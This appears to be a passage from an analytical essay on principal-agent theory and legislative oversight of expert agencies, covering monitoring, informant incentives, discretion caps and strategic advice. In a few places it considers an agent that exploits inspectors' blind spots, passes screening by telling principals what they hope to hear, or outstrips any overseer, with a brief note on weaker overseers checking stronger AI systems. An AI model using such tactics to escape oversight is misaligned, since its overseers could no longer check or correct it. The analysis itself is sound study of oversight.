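The likely explanation is that people can complain about an arrest more easily than about a failure to arrest. A suspect knows about the arrest and which officer made it, but a burglary victim usually doesn't know that an officer drove past the burglar an hour earlier. Drug and prostitution offenses may have no victim to complain when police don't make an arrest, which fits the larger fall in those arrests.

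Some of the lost arrests may have been ones that officers should never have made. Rampart was a scandal about serious police misconduct, and the oversight was presumably meant partly to prevent bad arrests. The fall was largest in mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods and smallest in white ones, but we can't tell from the arrest figures how much of that was relief from abusive policing and how much was neglect. Still, a 40 per cent fall looks far too big to consist only of bad arrests.

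Prendergast thinks the alternative also has problems. Overseers inside an agency tend to be biased against the people who complain, while outside investigators make officers worry too much about being investigated.

### Inspecting work that the inspector can't judge

If complaints are so unreliable, a legislature might go back to patrols. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, legislators who pay for a patrol learn the true state of the world. That assumption is reasonable when inspectors are looking for cracks in bridges, but when there is an evaluation gap, the legislature can pay for an inspection and learn almost nothing.

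Suppose an agency makes a very large number of decisions, ten of which are bad. Inspectors read a random tenth of the decisions and recognise 90 per cent of the bad ones they read. Each bad decision has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. If the work becomes so difficult that inspectors recognise only 1 per cent of the bad decisions they read, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or less than 10 per cent, even if they read every decision.

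The last column of the table gives the penalty that would deter an agency that cares only about the average result, as a multiple of what the agency gains from each bad decision.

| Share of decisions inspected | Chance of recognising a bad one | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 61% | 11 times the gain |
| 100% | 90% | almost 100% | 1.1 times the gain |
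| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1,000 times the gain |
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% | 100 times the gain |

Very large penalties don't make up for inspectors who can't recognise bad work, because those inspectors will also condemn good work. If they object to 1 per cent of sound decisions and 1 per cent of bad ones, they might as well be choosing at random, and a larger penalty only makes the agent more afraid of arbitrary punishment. Reading everything twice won't help much either, because an inspector who couldn't see a flaw the first time probably won't see it the second.

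The figures are also too optimistic if the agent understands the inspectors. A 1 per cent chance of recognition might be an average over some crude errors they would certainly spot and many subtle ones they would never spot. An agent that wanted to drift could then make only the subtle ones.

### When victims would know

A fire alarm could make up for the inspectors' ignorance, since people hurt by a decision may know they were hurt even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. This works less well when the harm forms a pattern that no single victim can see. In the summer of 2000, Americans learned that failures of Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths over several years. Families didn't need engineering knowledge to recognise a crash, but each saw only one, and the pattern was visible only to someone who could compare many.

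Congress reacted by ordering the road safety agency to build a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. By Feinstein's account, the agency delayed until a House subcommittee criticised it at a hearing in 2002, then finished the first phase nine months later and issued its first recall based on the data two years after that. I think this example is encouraging for principals who lack expertise, because someone who couldn't find the defect in a tyre can still notice that one brand has too many accidents.

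Counting is much less useful for the solvent's slow, hard-to-trace cancers. Statisticians could eventually compare towns if the towns had different limits, but they can't under a single national limit.

That leaves other toxicologists, and most of those with a reason to speak up would work for the manufacturers. If the agency set the limit at 6 when the legislature would want 10, the manufacturers would object and might well get it raised. But they would be equally happy if it rose to 14, and the people drinking the water would not notice.

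The best person to raise an alarm is often someone who does the same job as the agent and has seen the same evidence, because they can recognise an expert's mistake when most of its victims can't. Cameron and Gordon give an example from the American courts of appeals, where three judges usually decide a case together. If two of them depart from the Supreme Court's doctrine, the third can dissent, which alerts the Supreme Court to a case it might otherwise have ignored. This works less well if the third judge has extreme views, because she may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention.

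Even a colleague could not identify the victims of some errors. If a regulator wrongly rejects a medicine, the patients it would have saved die of their disease, and their families have no particular reason to blame the regulator. The same is true of people who would have gained from a better policy that the agency never mentioned.

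## Telling delegation from abdication, 1991–1998

By 1990 political scientists had described many ways for a legislature to control an expert agency, along with reasons to doubt each of them. They had no test for abdication, which is delegation that leaves the principal unable to protect its interests against the agent. Critics of Congress tended to infer abdication from how much power Congress had delegated. *The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins 1991) challenged that inference by studying how the parties in Congress handle the federal budget.

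Kiewiet and McCubbins disputed the "abdication hypothesis", the conventional view that a Congress which delegates authority eventually loses it altogether. As Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins* summarises this view, agents enlarge their powers, Congress can't take those powers back, and it then creates another agent to watch the first, as when the General Accounting Office began checking spending that the Treasury already audited. Kiewiet and McCubbins conceded that Congress is bad at monitoring agents after the fact, but they thought the success of delegation depended on how well Congress delegated rather than how much.

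They grouped the available remedies under four headings. Two apply before the agent starts work. In contract design, the principal sets the agent's duties and rewards so that it gains by doing what the principal wants. In screening and selection, the principal looks for an agent that already wants roughly the right things. Afterwards, the principal can use monitoring and reporting requirements, including police patrols and fire alarms, or institutional checks, which let somebody else block the agent. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* gives an example of a check from workplace safety, where one federal body originally had to identify a hazard before another could issue a rule about it.

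### The evidence from the budget

Party leaders in Congress have a lot of influence over which bills reach a vote, and they could use it against the members who chose them. Kiewiet and McCubbins found that leaders tend to come from the ideological middle of their party. Careful screening would produce this pattern, but majority votes also tend to produce it when members aren't thinking about how to control their leaders.

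Kiewiet and McCubbins thought the House Appropriations Committee could limit spending only as strictly as the majority wished. Scholars had traditionally seen the committee as a guardian of the Treasury, which cut the spending that members wanted for their own districts. But a majority that wants to spend more or less than the committee does can override it or manipulate the budget process. McCubbins adds that the budget and appropriations committees can change or reject proposals from the committees that deal with agencies every day, so a committee that has grown too friendly with an agency can't give it whatever it wants.

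The most disputed case was the president's role in the budget. In 1921 Congress gave the president the job of proposing an annual budget and created a Bureau of the Budget to prepare it. The bureau later claimed "central clearance", the right to approve agencies' spending requests, legislative proposals and prepared testimony before Congress saw them. This looks very much like abdication, because Congress seems to have let the president decide what it would hear.

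Kiewiet and McCubbins read the episode differently. Treasury secretaries had been collecting and revising departments' budget requests long before 1921, and presidents as far back as John Quincy Adams had influenced the requests this way. The Republican majority of 1921 wanted austerity because it faced large war debts, a steeply progressive income tax and a civil service full of Democrats it couldn't easily dismiss, and a central budget office served that aim. The bureau also couldn't cut Congress off from the agencies. It could clear a department head's prepared statement but not the answers to a subcommittee's questions, and Congress could order agencies to supply information. By Wikisum's account, Kiewiet and McCubbins blamed later quarrels over the bureau on divided government, when the president and the majority in Congress belong to different parties.

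This is good evidence that Congress delegated on purpose, but weaker evidence against abdication, because the motives of the 1921 majority don't show whether a later majority with other aims could have taken the power back. Budgets are also unusually easy for a principal without expertise to judge, since every legislator can compare this year's figure with last year's, whereas comparing two limits on a solvent requires knowledge of toxicology.

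### Two conditions for control

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) argued that both sides of the debate over delegation were still largely assuming their conclusions in the early 1990s. Some scholars assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators, and so equated delegation with abdication. Others assumed that oversight would prevent this. Lupia and McCubbins wanted to derive the answer from a model.

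*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) presents a version in which an expert agent makes a proposal and the legislature either accepts it or keeps the existing policy. Everyone knows what the existing policy does, but only the agent knows what the proposal would do. The result depends on two conditions, which McCubbins later gave short names. The knowledge condition holds if the legislature can tell whether the proposal would be better for it than the existing policy. The incentive condition holds if the agent does best by proposing what the legislature would want.

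The solvent example can show all four combinations. As before, the legislature would want a limit of 10 micrograms per litre if it knew the toxicology, and the agency wants 6. Suppose the existing limit is 13. That is 3 more than the legislature would want, so only a limit between 7 and 13 would be an improvement for it.

| Knowledge condition | Incentive condition | What the agency proposes | Result for the legislature |
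| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds | Holds | 10 | It accepts and gets exactly what it would want |
| Holds | Fails | Just over 7, because the legislature would reject 6 | It accepts and is very slightly better off |
| Fails | Holds | 10 | It may reject 10 by mistake, and then keeps 13 |
| Fails | Fails | 6 | It may accept, and is then 4 away instead of 3 |

The last row is the only case in which delegation can leave the legislature worse off than the existing policy would. A principal therefore needs one of the conditions to avoid harm, and both to be sure of the full benefit. In the second row, the legislature is safe from abdication in this sense but gets very little from its experts, because the agency takes nearly all of the gain, much as Niskanen's bureau did when it offered 40 kilometres of water main or nothing.

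Even in the last row, accepting can be reasonable. Suppose three agencies in four are loyal and would propose 10, while the fourth would propose 6, and the legislature can't tell them apart. If it accepts every proposal, the outcome is on average 1 away from its ideal, compared with 3 if it rejects them all. Accepting is therefore the right choice, even though the legislature will sometimes regret it. But this calculation requires a reasonable estimate of how many agencies are loyal, which is much harder to make for a new kind of agent than for a fifth environmental agency.

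In the model, the legislature also has a right to refuse. Lupia and McCubbins exclude agents that can impose their will, and McCubbins lists an agent's power to act without prior consent as one cause of agency loss. If the agency's limit takes effect unless Congress passes a new law, Congress can't stop a bad limit just by recognising it.

### How to learn from someone who might lie

A legislature could try to meet the incentive condition by choosing a loyal agent, but Lupia and McCubbins think effective screening is often difficult, which leaves the knowledge condition. To meet that, the legislature can study the subject itself, which may take years, or ask the agent or an informed third party, either of whom may lie. Lupia and McCubbins propose that the legislature look at the informant's incentives. Someone who can't assess a statement about toxicology may still be able to tell whether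 the speaker had a reason to make it up. They identify four conditions under which this can work.

One way a legislature can learn from a better-informed agent is by observing the agent take a costly action. If making a proposal costs the agent $100, the agent must value the change at $100 or more, so the legislature can rule out a trivial change. The cost shows how much the agent cares about the change but not whether the legislature should agree to it. Lupia and McCubbins expect costly action to help most when the legislature feels very differently about small and large changes.

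Another is a penalty for lying, such as the loss of a valuable reputation. In their example, the legislature doesn't know whether the agent has proposed X or Y, but an informant does. He receives $19 if the legislature accepts X, $24 if it accepts Y and $11 if it rejects the proposal. Lying costs him $10. It is therefore worth lying to get Y accepted, which gains him $24 − $11 = $13, but not to get X accepted, which gains him only $19 − $11 = $8.

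A fixed penalty deters the informant from lying only when he would gain less from the lie than he would lose from the penalty. Suppose his gain from proposal Y is larger than the penalty and his gain from proposal X is smaller. Without a penalty he would praise both, and the legislature would learn nothing from his praise. With the penalty, if X is harmful and Y is good, he praises only Y, and the legislature can believe him. But if Y is the harmful one, he still praises both, and the penalty has no effect.

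The example also assumes that every lie is detected. In the full model, the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of verification. If that chance is 70 per cent, the expected penalty is only $7, less than the $8 the informant would gain by lying about X, so he lies about X as well. He is deterred only if the chance is at least 80 per cent, which raises the expected penalty to at least $8.

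That threshold applies if the lie comes to light after the vote. If it comes to light before the vote, the liar pays the penalty and fails to get X accepted. His expected payoff from lying is then 19 − 18v, where v is the chance of detection. This is less than the $11 he gets for honesty once v exceeds about 44 per cent. A check before the vote can also deter the lie about Y once v exceeds about 57 per cent, although certain detection after the vote would not. (These thresholds extend Lupia and McCubbins's example.) A legislature with a limited budget for checking should therefore spend it before it votes.

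Shared preferences can replace penalties. If the informant is certain to want the same outcome as the legislature, he has no reason to mislead it. If he is certain to want the opposite, the legislature should ignore him rather than do the reverse of what he recommends, because he would expect the reversal and change his recommendation.

The last condition is that a second informant can verify what the first one says. The second informant must know the subject and have a reason to reveal the truth, either because he faces costs or penalties himself or because he is known to want the opposite of what the first informant wants. Lupia and McCubbins see verification as the main reason competition helps legislators, since a witness is less likely to lie if he thinks an informed opponent will speak next.

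### Three legislatures compared

Lupia and McCubbins then asked which legislatures have the most people who can do this verification. They ranked the United States first because the president and both chambers compete to set the agenda, and because the budget and appropriations committees in each chamber have reason to contradict the committees that write policy.

The next case was Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party had dominated government for decades until 1993, the upper house had little power over budgets, and there was no separately elected president. But the party had its own committees that examined bills before they reached the floor, and "policy tribes", groups of members who knew a particular field and lobbied the ministries about it. Councils that brought officials together with scholars and interest groups gave backbenchers, the members without government posts, another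 source of information. British backbenchers had no equivalent of these bodies, and Britain's legislative committees were temporary.

Members benefit from what they learn only if they can act on it. American candidates win their nominations in primary elections and build personal followings, so party leaders can't easily end their careers. British candidates need the party's endorsement, so a backbencher who discovers that a minister's bill is bad would have to lead a revolt against the leaders who control her career, and each of her colleagues would prefer that someone else did it. Japanese members fell in between, because they could build personal support but depended on party leaders for money and could not vote against them.

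The ranking is plausible, but it is based on counting institutions, not on measuring how often legislators recognised a bad proposal. It also leaves out the British opposition, which has a strong motive to expose a minister's mistakes, though it usually has less information than the civil service. Having more verifiers also matters much less if none of them understands the proposal.

### Coin tosses and talk-show hosts

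In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins turned to citizens and asked when people who know little about politics can still choose well. They counted a choice as competent if the person would have made the same one with more information. Lupia's lecture slides, *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), lay out the mathematics and the experiments.

In the basic model, a speaker tells a listener that an option is better or worse than the alternative. The listener thinks there is a probability c that they have common interests and a probability k that the speaker knows which option is better. Without penalties or other outside forces, the speaker can persuade the listener only if c is greater than one half and k is greater than zero.

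A simplified case shows why. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset, informed allies tell the truth, informed opponents lie, and speakers who don't know the answer are right half the time. Then:

chance that the advice is right = ½ + k(c − ½)

If c is 0.8 and k is 0.5, the advice is right 65 per cent of the time, but if c is 0.5 or k is 0, it is no better than a coin toss.

In the laboratory version, a subject playing the voter predicted real coin tosses she couldn't see and earned $1 for each correct prediction. An adviser told her "heads" or "tails" and was free to lie. Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser shared her interests and whether he knew how the coin had landed. In some trials, the experimenters fined the adviser for false statements, charged him for speaking, or added a chance that the voter would receive the true answer instead of his.

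The theory predicted that voters would follow the advice and predict well when the fine or the chance of verification was large enough. Lupia concludes that in a range of these settings people could choose competently without detailed knowledge. In other trials, the theory predicted persuasion without competence, because a voter with good reason to think the adviser is probably an ally will trust him even when the die has secretly made him an opponent. Persuasion depends on what the voter believes about the adviser, but that belief must be true for the voter to choose well.

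The researchers also tested the theory outside the laboratory, in a telephone survey of 1,464 people about spending on prisons. They told randomly chosen groups that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed the spending. A fifth of the sample heard about neither host. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them. Shared ideology mattered through its effect on those beliefs. The result supports the account of persuasion, but it can't show that respondents were right about what either host knew.

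Lupia's exit poll on car insurance in California comes closer to testing competence. In 1988 voters faced five rival ballot proposals after campaigns costing more than $80 million. Poorly informed voters who knew about endorsements voted much like well-informed ones. This is only partly reassuring for a principal who knows much less than the agent. The well-informed voters were still ordinary citizens, and voting like them would not help if they did not understand the proposals either.

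In *Representation or abdication?*, Lupia and McCubbins (2000) later rejected the view that delegation amounts to abdication in modern democracy generally, emphasizing institutions that help citizens.

### Who vouches for the informant?

A principal who relies on an informant has to understand the informant's incentives rather than the agent's area of expertise. In the example with X and Y, the legislature must know the informant's payoffs, the penalty and the chance of detection. If it is wrong about any of them, it may believe a lie. It could ask someone else about the informant, but then it would need to know that person's incentives as well.

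Later experiments suggest that this is a serious weakness. In the experiments used in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (Boudreau 2007), 450 students earned money by solving maths problems with the help of other people's statements. An endorser's statement consistently improved the answers of both sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects only when the endorser's incentives were clear. Competition between two experts did not necessarily make both tell the truth, and subjects learned from them only when the experimenters added institutions such as penalties.

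The institutions may not need to be severe, though. *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?* reports that small penalties and slim chances of verification could work as well as large ones at closing the gap between sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects, at least over the range tested. This is encouraging for legislatures that can't threaten much. But in a maths test or a coin toss, the experimenters know the right answer and can choose to punish a lie with certainty, while a legislature facing an evaluation gap has nobody who can do the same.

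*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) partly answers the objection about incentives. Legislators usually know what interest groups want, because their careers depend on it. In Bawn's example, Congress is more likely to know what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association thinks about air quality standards than what current policy achieves. Such groups have taken public positions for decades, and legislators would find it much harder to tell what a new informant without that history wants.

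Bawn also notes that interest groups tend to hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, which limits what legislators can learn from their reports. Suppose the solvent's manufacturers want no limit and an environmental group wants the solvent banned. However toxic the solvent is, the manufacturers will object to any limit below 13 and the environmental group will applaud any such limit. The legislature therefore learns nothing from hearing them, even though it knows exactly what both groups want. It would learn something if the manufacturers accepted a stricter limit, because they would be speaking against their own interest.

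### When nobody can match the agent

If the agent understood its subject so much better than everyone else that no informant could assess its proposals, verification would suffer most directly. A rival committee would still want to expose a bad proposal, but it couldn't recognize one. The American advantage in numbers would shrink, since adding committees helps little when none of them can judge a proposal. American legislators would still be free to vote against their leaders, but they would have less idea when to do so.

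Penalties for lying weaken at the same time, because they depend on detection. If only 1 per cent of lies are detected after the vote, the penalty must be $800 to deter the informant from a lie about X that gains him $8. As with inspections, a penalty that large would also frighten honest experts.

Institutions can partly satisfy both conditions by choosing which statements to rely on. A verifier needs only to compare one proposal with the existing policy, and some claims are far easier to check than to produce. Finding the factors of 1,001 takes a little work, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 7 × 11 × 13 equals 1,001. (Experiments are needed to show how far weaker overseers can use this to check stronger AI systems.) In the solvent case, the legislature could make the agency predict that a new filter will halve the concentration in tap water within a year, and cut the agency's budget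 if the prediction fails. A competent laboratory could check the result, so the legislature wouldn't need a rival to the agency. Predictions about cancers would still take too long to test.

A principal with no expertise can rely on an informant who shares its preferences, but only if the informant has some expertise. In the simplified formula, a perfectly loyal informant who has a 2 per cent chance of knowing the answer gives advice that is right 51 per cent of the time. If the legislature would lose three times as much by wrongly accepting a proposal as it would gain by rightly accepting one, it needs advice that is right more than 75 per cent of the time, so even a perfectly loyal informant must be more likely than not to know the answer.

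The agent is the only informant sure to know enough (its k is 1), and the legislature can rely on its word if the agent is likely enough to want what the legislature wants. An extreme knowledge gap therefore makes the principal depend more heavily on screening the agent, which Lupia and McCubbins considered difficult even with ordinary agents. If such a knowledgeable agent wanted to pass the screening, it would presumably be better than an ordinary one at working out what the principal hoped to hear.

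Costly action is the condition that requires the least knowledge. A legislator doesn't need to understand toxicology to see that the agency has spent two years and half its research budget on a proposal. The signal weakens if the agency becomes so capable that it can draft a proposal with almost no effort, but the legislature can restore it by allowing, say, three proposals a year. Because each proposal then uses up one of its chances, the agency will save them for what it wants most, though that may be what the legislature would reject if it understood the proposal.

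A legislature doesn't need expertise to refuse, either. Even if it can learn nothing, it can reject every proposal and keep the limit at 13. It gives up the informational gain but avoids the outcome in the last row of the table. How safe this is depends on whether everyone knows what the existing policy does, and Bawn's doubt about current air quality policy applies to water too. If the solvent is spreading to new wells, or if nobody knows how many people the present limit is harming, leaving the limit at 13 doesn't hold the harm at its current level.

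## How much discretion to grant a better-informed agent, 1982–2002

A legislature that can't judge an agency's proposals can let the agency decide within limits, instead of refusing every proposal or accepting whatever the agency decides. Congress might allow officials to set the support price for a crop anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent of parity, a benchmark based on what a farmer's produce could once buy. The officials can then use what they know about harvests and demand, but they can't go to 95 per cent however hard farmers' groups press them. Economists worked out how wide such limits should be in a simple case. Political scientists then used the same reasoning to explain why Congress writes some laws in detail and leaves others vague.

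### The best cap on a biased expert

In the spatial model, the outcome is the agent's policy p plus a shock ω that only the agent sees. The principal wants the outcome to be 0, and the agent wants it to be b. Suppose the shock is equally likely to be anything between −R and R, so a larger R means the principal knows less. The principal expects to lose R²/3, the variance of the shock, if it decides alone, and b² if it gives the agent full discretion.

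A cap can do better than either. The agent would like to set p = b − ω, which can range from b − R to b + R. Suppose the principal forbids any policy above c. If b − ω is no higher than c, the agent sets that policy and the outcome is b. Otherwise, the agent sets p = c and the outcome is c + ω.

The best cap is the policy the principal would choose for itself if all it knew was that the agent wanted to exceed the cap. That happens when ω lies between −R and b − c. The average shock in that range is (b − c − R)/2, and the principal would want a policy that offsets it:

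c = (R + c − b)/2, so c = R − b

The agent runs into this cap with probability b/R. The outcome is then equally likely to fall anywhere between −b and b, which costs the principal b²/3 on average instead of b². Putting the two cases together:

expected loss = (1 − b/R) × b² + (b/R) × b²/3 = b² − 2b³/(3R)

The formula holds as long as the bias b is smaller than R. If b is any larger, the principal should write the policy itself. The table gives example values.

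| R | b | Loss deciding alone | Loss with a free hand | Best cap | Loss with best cap | How often the cap binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 time in 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 | 2 times in 3 |
| 30 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 29 | 0.98 | 1 time in 30 |
| 30 | 15 | 300 | 225 | 15 | 150 | 1 time in 2 |

With R = 3 and b = 2, the principal does worse by giving the agent full discretion than by deciding alone, but delegating under a cap is better than either. The cap sometimes rules out the policy the principal wants. When R is 3, b is 1 and the shock is −3, the principal's ideal policy is 3 but the cap is 2. The principal accepts this because the agent would also choose 3 after milder shocks, when 3 is too high.

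The environmental agency in the solvent example leans towards strictness, so the statute restricts it by setting a lower bound on the limit it can choose. That bound might be 7 micrograms per litre. The legislature would want a limit of 6 if the solvent were exceptionally poisonous, but an agency free to choose 6 would choose it much more often than the legislature would want.

Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with introducing this problem in 1977. He proved that when the shock is uniform, losses are squared and the bias is constant, an interval of this kind does at least as well as any other set of permitted policies. Later economists showed that the result still holds when some of these assumptions are relaxed. It can fail if the agent's bias changes sharply with circumstances, in which case the principal may do best to let the agent choose between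 only two policies. Where an interval is best, a larger bias always means a tighter cap, which is the half of the ally principle that concerns discretion.

Holmström's agent already knows the shock. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to work to discover it, and the best list of permitted policies may then have a hole in the middle. Suppose the legislature forbids any limit between 8 and 12 micrograms. An agency that had done no research would probably have picked something around 10, to avoid being badly wrong in either direction. Now it must choose between 8 and 12, and it has a stronger reason to find out which is better. The price is that a diligent agency which discovers that 10 is right can't choose it. (They also find that a slightly biased agent can be better than an unbiased one, because the principal can rule out the agent's favourite guess without ruling out its own.)

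### Why Congress keeps some decisions

In 1988 Congress wanted to close surplus military bases but didn't want to name them. Since 1976 it had required a full environmental impact statement before any closure, and no bases closed in the next twelve years. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, use the episode to introduce a theory of when legislators delegate. Members tended to defend one another's bases. When a House committee proposed closing a naval base on Staten Island in 1990, the local representative warned her colleagues that theirs could be next, and she saved it. The Democratic majority didn't want to leave the choice to the Defense Department either, because it suspected that a Republican administration would choose bases in Democratic districts. In 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed a list in which more than 99 per cent of the lost jobs were in such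 districts.

Congress gave a twelve-member commission the job of choosing which military bases to close or reorganise. No more than half of its staff could have worked for the Defense Department, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The defence secretary had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. The commission chose 86 bases to close and 54 to reorganise, and Congress used almost the same procedure three more times.

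A Virginia congressman had the six-year rule inserted to protect Fort Monroe, though it sounds like a sensible limit on the commission's discretion. The savings from closing the fort would have taken at least 25 years to cover the cost of clearing its unexploded Civil War shells, so the commission spared it.

Little of this had to do with the commission's knowing more than Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore add the drawbacks of legislating to the model of delegation. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Making policy in Congress takes time, depends on committees whose members may have unusual views, and encourages members to trade favours. If Congress delegates the decision, policy may drift from what legislators want, because presidents, interest groups and officials influence what an agency does. Legislators delegate until the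 drawbacks of delegating more would outweigh those of legislating.

The costs are political because legislators in the theory want above all to be re-elected. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, contrast airline safety with taxation. Legislators get no credit when aeroplanes don't crash, and almost everyone wants the same thing, so Congress willingly leaves the details to experts. Tax law is at least as technical, but Congress writes it itself in enormous detail, because a legislator who writes a special exemption for an industry can expect its gratitude. So a lack of expertise isn't enough to make legislators give up a decision, and the decisions they keep may not be the ones they understand best.

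The president matters partly because he can block attempts to correct an agency. Suppose that the House wants a solvent limit of 8, the Senate 10 and the president 12, and that they pass a law intending a limit of 10. The agency wants 6. If the law lets the agency choose, it can set the limit at 8, and the House will refuse to join the Senate and the president in overturning that decision. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had treated the agency's discretion as the range of policies that no coalition will overturn. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that Congress can write a narrower range into the statute. If the law permits only limits from 9 to 11, the agency sets 9, and a court can enforce the range because a judge can easily check whether a limit falls within it.

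Epstein and O'Halloran had published an earlier version of the theory in 1994. According to Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran*, it predicts that Congress will delegate as little as possible when it has good information and firm control over agency decisions, even if the agency shares its preferences. Congress would not need the agency's discretion in that case because it would already know what to do.

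### The test on 257 laws

The theory predicts more discretion when the president's party controls Congress, when the committee that would otherwise write the policy has views unlike those of the whole chamber, and when the subject is complex. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 important American laws passed between 1947 and 1992.

They read a published summary of each law and counted the share of its main provisions that gave the executive some authority. They then looked for fourteen kinds of constraint, such as expiry dates, spending ceilings, compulsory hearings and duties to report. Their index works out as:

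discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − share of the fourteen constraints present)

A law that delegates in 10 of its 40 provisions and imposes 7 of the 14 constraints would score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The average score was 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 delegated nothing, including several on taxes, social security and the minimum wage.

Discretion was about 4 percentage points lower under divided government. That is a fairly large effect when the average is 18. Laws from committees with unusual views gave the executive more discretion, as did laws from committees that held many hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of complexity. The three factors had effects of roughly similar size. (The article's numbered list of predictions gets the one about committees backwards, but its argument and its results agree.)

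Their book shows that delegation varies widely by policy area. Laws from the House committees on taxation and the budget delegated the least authority, and those from the Armed Services Committee delegated the most. Laws on agriculture and public works also delegated a good deal, which is surprising because members are supposed to guard benefits for their districts in those areas.

Average discretion was high in the 1960s and lower in the 1980s. The share of provisions that delegated authority stayed roughly constant, but Congress attached more constraints to those provisions. Lowi was writing near the peak, and Epstein and O'Halloran think his alarm was understandable but that the trend later reversed.

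The evidence that Congress grants less discretion under divided government is weaker than it looks. The article's regressions don't control for time, and much of the divided government in the sample came in the 1970s and 1980s, when discretion was falling anyway. The exceptions are consistent with a decline over time. Democrats controlled Congress under both Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter, yet it gave Nixon, a Republican, more discretion in his first term than the overall pattern would suggest, and Carter, a Democrat, less. Growing distrust of the executive after Watergate could explain both.

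More fundamentally, the index counts provisions without weighing them. The Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969 gets the maximum score of 1, while the Air Quality Act of 1967 gets 0.49. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what was best. That single provision may have delegated more power than a dozen clauses about grants and advisory boards. The findings are evidence against the claim that Congress delegates without conditions, but they can't show how much of the policy those conditions left open.

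### Can the legislature write the limits?

Kathleen Bawn's *Political Control versus Expertise* (1995) distinguishes a legislature's uncertainty about what a policy will do from its uncertainty about what the agency will want. Procedures that tie an agency closely to legislators' wishes reduce the second uncertainty but also leave the agency less able to use its technical knowledge. In Bawn's model, legislators therefore allow more independence when the technical problems are hard and less when the agency's future preferences are in doubt.

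In the spatial model, suppose the legislature knows the agent's average bias b, but the actual bias varies around it with variance v. Giving the agent full discretion then produces an expected loss of b² + v, so the legislature does better by delegating only if this is less than R²/3, its expected loss from deciding alone. Greater uncertainty about toxicology makes delegation more attractive, but an equal increase in the variance of the toxicologists' bias cancels that gain. A new kind of agent may increase both kinds of uncertainty.

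In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured how tightly a law controlled officials by counting its words, on the view that longer laws on the same subject mostly contain more instructions. They applied this measure to American states' laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and to labour laws in parliamentary democracies. Conflict between the legislature and the executive made the states' laws longer, but mainly where legislators had the professional resources to write detailed ones. Parliaments wrote longer laws under coalition or minority governments than under single-party majority governments.

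Word counts are a crude measure, since a long law may mostly grant powers. But the finding about resources changes how to read the American evidence. Epstein and O'Halloran found more discretion in complex subjects and treated it as the legislators' choice. Some of it may instead exist because legislators wanted tighter limits but didn't know where to set them. If so, an agent with an extreme information advantage would have wide discretion whether or not its principal trusted it.

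Legislators who can't write the details of a law can also get them from someone else. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 contained many exact figures, but according to the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, Congress left most of the work on those figures to the industries that the tariffs would protect. Legislators may therefore have delegated to whoever drafted a statute, even when its detail makes them appear to have kept control.

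### Asking for advice instead

A legislature reluctant to give up a decision might ask the expert for advice and then decide for itself. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much it could learn from that advice. The adviser in their model can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

Suppose the right policy is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants a policy 0.1 higher than the right one. The adviser can't credibly report the exact number, because if the legislature believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. If the legislature then subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2.

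A vague report can still be honest. Suppose the adviser can say only "low", for anything under 0.3, or "high". The legislature then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right policy is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. It prefers the result of saying "low" whenever the right policy is below 0.3 and "high" whenever it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, if the legislature decides alone.

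The adviser can't be more precise than this. For the reports to be honest, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. With three ranges, the second would have to be at least 0.4 long and the third at least 0.8, which together are longer than the whole line. If the bias is 0.3, a second range alone would have to be more than 1.2 long, so there can be only one range and the advice conveys nothing.

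The table compares the options on this line. The calculations are illustrative, and R is one half because the line has a length of 1.

| Bias | Decides alone | Takes advice | Gives a free hand | Sets the best cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

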